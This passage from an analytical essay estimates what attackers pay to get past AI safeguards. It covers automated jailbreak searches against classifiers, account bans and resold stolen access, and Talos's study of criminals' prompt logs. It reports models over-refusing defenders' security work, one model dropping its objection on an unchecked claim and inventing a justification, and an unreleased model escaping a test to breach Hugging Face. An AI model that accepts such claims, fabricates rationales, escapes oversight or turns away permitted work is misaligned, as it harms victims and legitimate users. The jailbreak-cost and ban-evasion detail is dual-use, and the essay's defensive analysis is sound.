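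The best-of-50 scores probably overstate what an attacker would gain, because someone without AISI's marking scheme would have trouble telling which of the 50 answers was best. An answer that scores 68% may also lack something essential, and a novice might not notice. But Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

AISI identified Anthropic's system by its record in the 2025 demonstration. AISI's announcement gave no separate result for the version Anthropic had described a month earlier.

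### What an ordinary attacker would pay

The $330 and $210 cover only the queries. An attacker would also have to pay for development and for replacing closed accounts.

AISI spent months developing the attack. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Four 40-hour weeks at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $16,000, almost 50 times as much as the queries against Anthropic's system. An attacker working alone would probably need longer, since AISI withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details of the method. AISI also needed a separate jailbreak found by a person to keep the models themselves from refusing, though it says such jailbreaks are much easier to find.

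The result shows that a skilled team can beat Anthropic's classifiers without richer feedback than a refusal. It doesn't show that the classifiers fail against the people Anthropic designed them to resist, who have less skill, less time and smaller query budgets. AISI says those people would struggle to carry out this attack.

AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. The table shows the estimated cost of replacing accounts, based on the first section's invented limit of 20 flags per account and the 660,000 queries sent to Anthropic's system.

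| Share of queries flagged | Accounts used up | Cost at $0.50 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330 | $165 | $6,600 |
| 10% | 3,300 | $1,650 | $66,000 |
| 50% | 16,500 | $8,250 | $330,000 |

If the service flagged 1% of queries and accounts were cheap, the whole search would still cost less than $500, excluding development. If it flagged half and accounts were expensive, the accounts would cost a thousand times as much as the queries. Closing accounts after two flags would multiply all these costs by ten.

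Anthropic says that distillers used about 24,000 accounts, so even 16,500 would not be unprecedented. But the distillers mostly asked ordinary questions, and resellers supplied many of their accounts. Thousands of new accounts that each drew repeated flags for biological weapons would be much easier to notice.

If a company blocked the first jailbreak, a team that already had the software could search for another. AISI describes its attack as a general method that a company can't simply patch. The $330 is therefore closest to what a second search would cost a team that has the software and all the accounts it needs.

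In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this kind of effort into account. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique scores zero if it requires months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. AISI's attack would score zero on that measure if the scale covered biology, but the score would have to rise if someone published working software.

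In an earlier outline of the scale, from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), jailbreaks that need a lot of skilled prompting and many retries scored low for ease of use. That is reasonable when a person does the retrying, but a program can make 660,000 retries with little human effort. The number of retries is therefore a poor guide to how difficult an automated attack is to use.

### Monitoring, fixes and later tests

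AISI doubted that better classifiers alone would stop this kind of attack, and advised companies to use batch-level monitoring as well. The best time to catch the attacker is during the search, which takes hundreds of thousands of queries. The finished jailbreak needs few queries and may trigger no flags, and the attacker can use it from a new account.

Anthropic's lower false positive rate makes it easier to ban accounts for repeated flags. With a limit of 20 flags, an honest user who sends 100 queries a day would lose their account after about 53 days at the 2025 rate of 0.38%, and after 400 days at the lower rate of 0.05%. If flags expired after three months, few ordinary users would reach the limit at the lower rate.

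A biologist might reach the 20-flag limit much sooner. Someone sending 100 queries a day would reach it in four days if the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted life-science organisations broader access, which helps researchers at established institutions more than it helps a student working alone.

AISI shared its results with both companies before publishing, and each developed measures against this specific attack. Neither AISI nor the companies have announced what the same search would cost now, and a list of AISI's red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 includes no retest.

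OpenAI has published results of its own automated searches, though for cybersecurity. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model completed 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, compared with 83.0% when OpenAI turned blocking off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak no longer worked. New searches for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found other jailbreaks, and OpenAI took measures against those too.

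The September card also reports how often the model resists attack as the number of attempts grows, but those tests left out its classifiers. In a static test, also run without classifiers, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. This gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models.

### Vaguer or slower refusals

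Instagram could let a follow stand for a day before removing it, and the services that sold follows did not react. A chatbot can't hide a refusal this way, because the user is waiting for an answer. AISI's search used only whether each query got through, so a vaguer explanation of the refusal would not have stopped it.

Vague refusals might still slow other attacks. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who saw less information needed more queries, and more queries give batch-level monitoring more to detect. FAR.AI, a research organisation that studied layered safeguards in 2025, advised developers not to reveal which layer blocked a request.

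OpenAI's practice is consistent with that advice. It told the private companies testing GPT-6 Astra which stage had blocked a request, and said this let them look for weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would. But the card doesn't compare testers who had this feedback with testers who didn't, so it is unclear how much hiding this information would slow an attacker.

The secrecy also makes refusals harder for honest users to interpret. A programmer who gets a refusal with no explanation can't tell whether the model misunderstood the prompt or a classifier blocked the topic. Rewording might help in the first case, but in the second the programmer may need to apply for special access. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing what they block. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks that its classifiers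 are and aren't meant to stop. Programmers can check their tasks against the list, and attackers still don't learn which layer blocked a particular query.

Delaying refusals would mainly slow attackers who send one query at a time. If each refusal took a minute, 660,000 queries would take such an attacker up to 458 days, but sending 100 queries at once would cut that to less than five days. And if the service delayed only its refusals, the attacker could assume after a few seconds that a missing answer meant a block. To prevent this, the service would have to delay every answer, which would make it almost useless for conversation.

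Random errors would be even worse. As with spam filters, an attacker could largely cancel them out by repeating each query. If the classifier randomly reversed one decision in ten, sending every query three times would raise the cost of AISI's queries from $330 to about $990. The errors would also make the service refuse about 10% of harmless requests, 200 times the current rate, and allow a tenth of the harmful requests it now blocks.

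Another option is to answer with a weaker model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user still gets an answer, but the notice also gives an attacker one clear bit of feedback by showing that the request was blocked. Without the notice, the attacker would have to guess from the answer which model wrote it. An honest programmer would have to guess too, and might rely on the weaker model's code without realising it.

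Many honest users would be affected, because Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. When it retrained them in June, it warned that they would flag more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Opus 5. Because the classifiers make so many of these mistakes, the notice seems worth the information it gives attackers.

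### How long experts need

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said the team took about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew.

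AISI had broken every system it had tested, but the time this took also depended on the topic and the company. On one model, breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

Seven hours is far less than the 3,700 hours participants spent finding one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demonstration. Many of those hours went into failed attempts, and AISI's testers do this work every day, so a crowd's total hours can make a safeguard look much stronger than it would be against a specialist. At an assumed $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700, which is more than AISI's automated queries cost but far less than several weeks of work reproducing the software.

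The published results for 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity:

| Model | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, reported in 2025 | Biology | About 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mainly cybersecurity | Four private teams found no qualifying jailbreak; no hours given |

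AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every harmful cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. OpenAI dealt with the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find more.

An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than AISI. During the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and see the classifiers' decisions as they happened. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had also switched off some of its protections and enforcement so that AISI could examine individual parts. Anthropic likewise let AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of Constitutional Classifiers before using them on Claude Opus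 4 and 4.1. Such testing is a sensible way to find flaws before attackers do, but the resulting times are better for comparing safeguards tested under similar conditions than for predicting how long an outsider would take.

The GPT-6 Astra result may reflect a real improvement, but the testers were also different. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI meant to block and didn't make the model much worse at its tasks.

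Anthropic has published no comparable times for its 2026 models. On 30 June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the model had been public for only about three days before Anthropic suspended it under a US government order. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, which Anthropic denied. Amazon researchers also got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. For Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which is a narrower claim than that nobody had found a universal one.

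Davies called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". Attackers develop better methods as safeguards improve, so a model that takes seven hours to break in 2026 may be better protected than one that took seven hours in 2025.

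## What real misuse cost, from criminals' prompt logs

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, studied criminals' prompt logs and found no sophisticated evasion. The criminals mostly just told the model they were allowed to do what they were asking. This unverified claim was often enough, whichever company's model they were using. By contrast, AISI spent months building a search that could get past the classifiers on Claude and GPT-5.

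The two results concern different safeguards. AISI attacked classifiers that guard against biological weapons, a subject few people need detailed help with. The criminals asked for help writing software and testing computer systems, as honest security professionals do every day. In *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models were "in a tough spot" because they have to support those professionals.

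### Logs left in the open

The logs came from computers running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These tools can edit files and run commands, and they store the user's prompts on the machine. According to Axios, the criminals exposed the logs through mistakes in their own security.

The sample is therefore biased towards careless people. Careful criminals kept their logs to themselves, and anyone who used a chatbot in a browser probably left no such file. People who gave up after one refusal may be missing too, because short failed conversations give researchers little to write about. Talos published case histories but no overall refusal rate, so we can't tell from the study how often models refuse criminals' requests. It is more useful for showing how much extra work refusals made for people who kept going. If careless users got help without any special skill,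 careful ones presumably could have too.

### A refusal that came after the tool

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or server with traffic from many machines until it stops working. One operator in the logs, who knew little about programming, wanted a tool for such attacks and claimed it was for testing defences on a home network. The model responded with some questions about the target and then wrote the tool, although Talos thought the operator's wording had already revealed the real purpose.

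The purpose became clearer during repairs, when the operator complained that some machines were failing to connect. These turned out to be Android televisions, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. Objections began to appear in the model's replies and grew stronger as the operator kept insisting that they owned the machines. Talos says this went on "for quite some time" but doesn't give the number of hours.

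By then the operator had a basic version that worked. Closing the account would not have taken it back, just as closing a distiller's account doesn't recover the answers already stored. The late refusals still helped somewhat, because someone who can't program needs help whenever the tool breaks, and the operator now had to argue with the model for each repair. A skilled programmer could have finished the tool alone.

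### A claim that nobody checked

Another operator knew a lot about bulk email but much less about programming. Over five recorded sessions, an AI assistant built and ran a system designed to handle tens of millions of old addresses, sending each one a harmless-looking message. If the message arrived, the operator knew the mailbox was still in use and could write to it again. A tiny image in the message, like those spammers once used to test filters, showed whether the recipient had opened it.

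When the operator asked whether the plan was legal, the model objected that people on one of the lists had never signed up for the service named in the messages, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator disputed the legal point, but the model kept its main objection. Then the operator claimed that the recipients were the service's own former users. The model reversed its assessment, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", and made up an explanation for why the lists carried other companies' names.

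Talos found good reasons to doubt the claim. The operator had elsewhere described the lists as other companies' audiences, and from 2009 to 2011 people publicly accused the service of taking contacts from their address books without consent. The model had some of this evidence but accepted the claim anyway. The operator overcame its objection with a couple of replies, which probably took a few minutes.

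Gmail caused the operator more trouble. The messages' digital signatures failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited how much of the mail it accepted. A sender can't get past that check with a persuasive explanation, because Gmail tests the signature itself.

### Where the rest of the time went

In several other cases, the operators' main difficulty was getting an attack to work. One assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions and found recordings from private cameras, but a later attempt to take over a server failed. Another operator's assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without finding one that worked. A third operator, probably a French speaker, had a list of 9,180 internet-connected systems and collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. That rate is acceptable to someone who doesn't care which systems they break into, and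 the owners of the other 9,126 have little reason to share information with each other.

Novices got programs that technically worked but could not improve them much, while experienced operators built what Talos called "highly effective platforms". Some novices also tried to save money. One would-be bug hunter repeatedly told the model to use as few tokens as possible while asking it to look for every kind of serious flaw at once.

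The models refused some requests. One declined to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation and refused to make a fake staff form for stealing passwords. Yet in other conversations the same operator got help with password attacks after briefly claiming ownership. Talos also saw criminals split harmful work into innocent-looking parts, a tactic that Brown's and Sun's teams studied in simulations. One toolkit that did this ran for several months with almost no refusals.

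### Switching to a model that doesn't refuse

A Spanish-speaking operator looked for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to get at users' cryptocurrency. The operator spent a lot of time trying to get past the first model's objections, then switched to an uncensored model, meaning one with its safety restrictions removed or never added. That model did the work without objections, and the operator's AI agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

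Switching puts a ceiling on what a safeguard can cost an attacker, who has no reason to spend more on getting past one model than it would cost to use another that is good enough:

cost to the attacker = the lower of (cost of getting past the safeguard) and (cost of switching + value lost by using the other model)

Suppose an attacker values their time at $20 an hour and can switch to another model in five hours with no loss in quality. Whether the safeguard takes 10 hours or 10,000 hours to beat, this attacker will switch, which costs $100 of their time. The stronger safeguard matters only against someone who needs what the guarded model does better, such as a state-backed team attacking a well-defended target.

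Sources disagree about how much attackers lose by switching from closed models, which run only on their makers' services, to models anyone can download. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that downloadable models have made up most of the gap in reasoning, and names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as models with far fewer restrictions. It reports that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own machines after being banned by providers. But according to Axios, the hackers in the August study mostly used closed models. Either those models were noticeably better or more convenient, or they refused so rarely that few hackers had a reason to switch. The choice of logs also favours closed models, because several of the tools come from companies that make such models.

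OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A company with a strict model may then see only the harmless stages.

### Using someone else's account

Axios reported that some of the criminals appeared to be avoiding payment for their queries by using businesses' compromised AI accounts and access tokens, the digital keys that let a program use an account without logging in. One of Talos's cases involved an attempt to get free use of AI models from a service that resold them.

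*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an investigation of this trade by the identity company Okta. In April, a software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised. That amount would pay for the queries in about 75 of AISI's searches against Anthropic's classifiers. Another organisation was billed nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud.

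Thieves often steal a session token, which keeps a user logged in, so they need neither the password nor the code sent to the owner's phone. In August 2026, data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries appeared on Telegram. It contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies.

Resellers sell access through stolen accounts, or through fake ones that collect free credits meant for new customers and startups. The last column of the table shows how many queries a buyer gets for the official price of 100 queries.

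| Source | Price | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*: one site offering over 30 AI providers | 40–60% off | 167–250 |
| Kirk: underground sellers | sometimes 70–90% off | 333–1,000 |
| *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*: Claude for developers in China | as little as 10% of the usual price | up to 1,000 |

Sellers also offer a fixed number of requests of any length, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. This lets a buyer pay for a query budget directly.

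Besides getting a discount, buyers of resold access use accounts opened by someone else, so a ban mostly hurts the reseller or the theft victim. One reseller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. Mixing a buyer's requests with other customers' can also hide the buyer, as it hid the distillers. Buyers do take some risks, since the reseller can read everything they send and the service may disappear suddenly.

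Creating the fake accounts can look fairly ordinary from any one internet address. In one month, Okta recorded over 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, from 251 addresses. Each address averaged about 14 attempts a day, few enough to pass a loose rate limit, but the total was easy to spot.

Companies can sue the people who resell access to AI services instead of the buyers. In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people, according to Information Security Buzz. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced an amended complaint that named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft accuses the group of using customers' exposed login details to reach AI services, altering what the services would do, and reselling the access. The buyers produced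 harmful material, including sexual images of people who had not consented.

A lawsuit of this kind can disrupt many attackers at once, because one group supplies them all. But it is slow, and an American civil judgment may have little effect on a defendant in Iran. The lawsuit didn't end the trade. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as attributing the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

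The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good security would stop nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. If the NCSC is right, fixing those weaknesses would protect potential victims whichever model the attacker uses.

### Bans and how long they last

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2025, it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%.

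The reversals in 2026 amount to only 0.4% of the bans, but that figure leaves out wrongly banned people who never appealed. If everyone had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably much too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Even 42,000 is a lot of people to lock out by mistake, and some may have relied on the service for work.

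The total is also a poor measure of crime, because it includes every breach of Anthropic's terms, even use from countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only a subset of its bans.

Anthropic's next threat report covers cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, and only one case, which concerned distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Fable's stricter classifiers may partly explain why there was only one, but the first Fable model came out only in June, and the report can't include undetected misuse.

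Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warns that AI is weakening an older defence against attackers. Defenders used to learn to recognise a hacking tool, which forced its users to build or buy another. Attackers can now use AI to alter their tools quickly and easily, so a fixed list of known tools goes out of date sooner. This shortens the Mutate phase of Facebook's four-phase cycle.

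It is hard to tell how soon banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban, but doesn't include how long that took. Anthropic also doesn't report how quickly resellers replaced distillers' banned accounts.

How much a ban disrupts an attacker depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace. If an account lasts a week before the provider closes it and a replacement takes an hour, the attacker loses less than 1% of their working time. If the account lasts an hour and a replacement takes a day, they lose 96%. Providers could publish both figures for the groups they track, which would reveal more about the effect of bans than the number of accounts closed.

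### What refusals cost defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models on commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, so the services' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the team tried as Claude Opus and Fable.

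The team switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own computers, so the stolen passwords in the log never left the company. It finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Talos says the refusal delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how long. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The intruder turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards. The incident is therefore a poor example of a criminal getting past a safeguard, though it does show a safeguard stopping the victim.

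Hugging Face had an unusually easy alternative because its business is downloadable models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other organisations to test commercial models on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a local model in reserve. Talos adds that buying the hardware can take months and that few security teams have the staff to run it. A service that hosts a customer's chosen model avoids some of these problems, but dedicated capacity is often scarce. Criminals face some of the same obstacles, though they can also use stolen accounts and don't need a legal department's approval.

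Models also refuse requests from defenders outside emergencies. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 examples from a US student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning.

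Claiming that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. This seems to contradict the Talos logs, in which such claims often worked, but the models and settings differed, and the criminals could also try again. Suppose a model accepts an unverified claim 30% of the time and each try is independent. A criminal who tries five times then has an 83% chance of getting help, compared with 30% for a student who asks once. Such refusals filter out people who give up easily, many of whom are honest.

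Even with fewer refusals, defenders would still be at a disadvantage to attackers. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). One reason is that autonomous defence systems aren't mature enough to rely on. If an attacker's agent crashes a stranger's server, the attacker can move on to the next one, but a hospital can't risk a defence system crashing its own servers.

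### Access for verified defenders

With verified access, the provider checks who a customer is instead of relying on the customer's claim, then lets them do work that it blocks for everyone else. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that OpenAI has given organisations, including UK banks, access to a specialist model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. OpenAI has also expanded a programme called Daybreak, which helps find and fix flaws in open-source software.

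This directly addresses the weakness in Talos's logs, where saying "I have permission" took no effort. Faking an identity is harder than typing a false claim, and a real identity gives investigators someone to find. Checking identities could also let a provider be stricter with strangers without shutting out the security teams it has approved.

An identity check doesn't show that a customer has permission to attack a particular system. One operator in the logs appeared to be a junior security tester with some genuine clients, but tested passwords against a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. A provider could ask for a list of approved systems and confirm it with the systems' owners. In one of Talos's cases, an apparently honest researcher had already given the model such a list, taken from a company's private bug bounty. Checking every list would take staff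 and time, and small clients may not have anyone to answer the provider's questions.

Verified accounts are also worth more to thieves, because a criminal with a bank employee's session token would get the bank's wider permissions along with its query budget. Kirk recommends capping spending and restricting access keys to known internet addresses, which would make a stolen key much less useful. Those limits should be a condition of verified access, even though they would inconvenience a security team working from a hotel or a client's office.

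Like OpenAI's programme for life-science researchers, these programmes favour established institutions, so volunteers who maintain free software may need someone to vouch for them. Defenders also need to get access before an attack. An intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when a first-time applicant might have waited until Monday for an answer.
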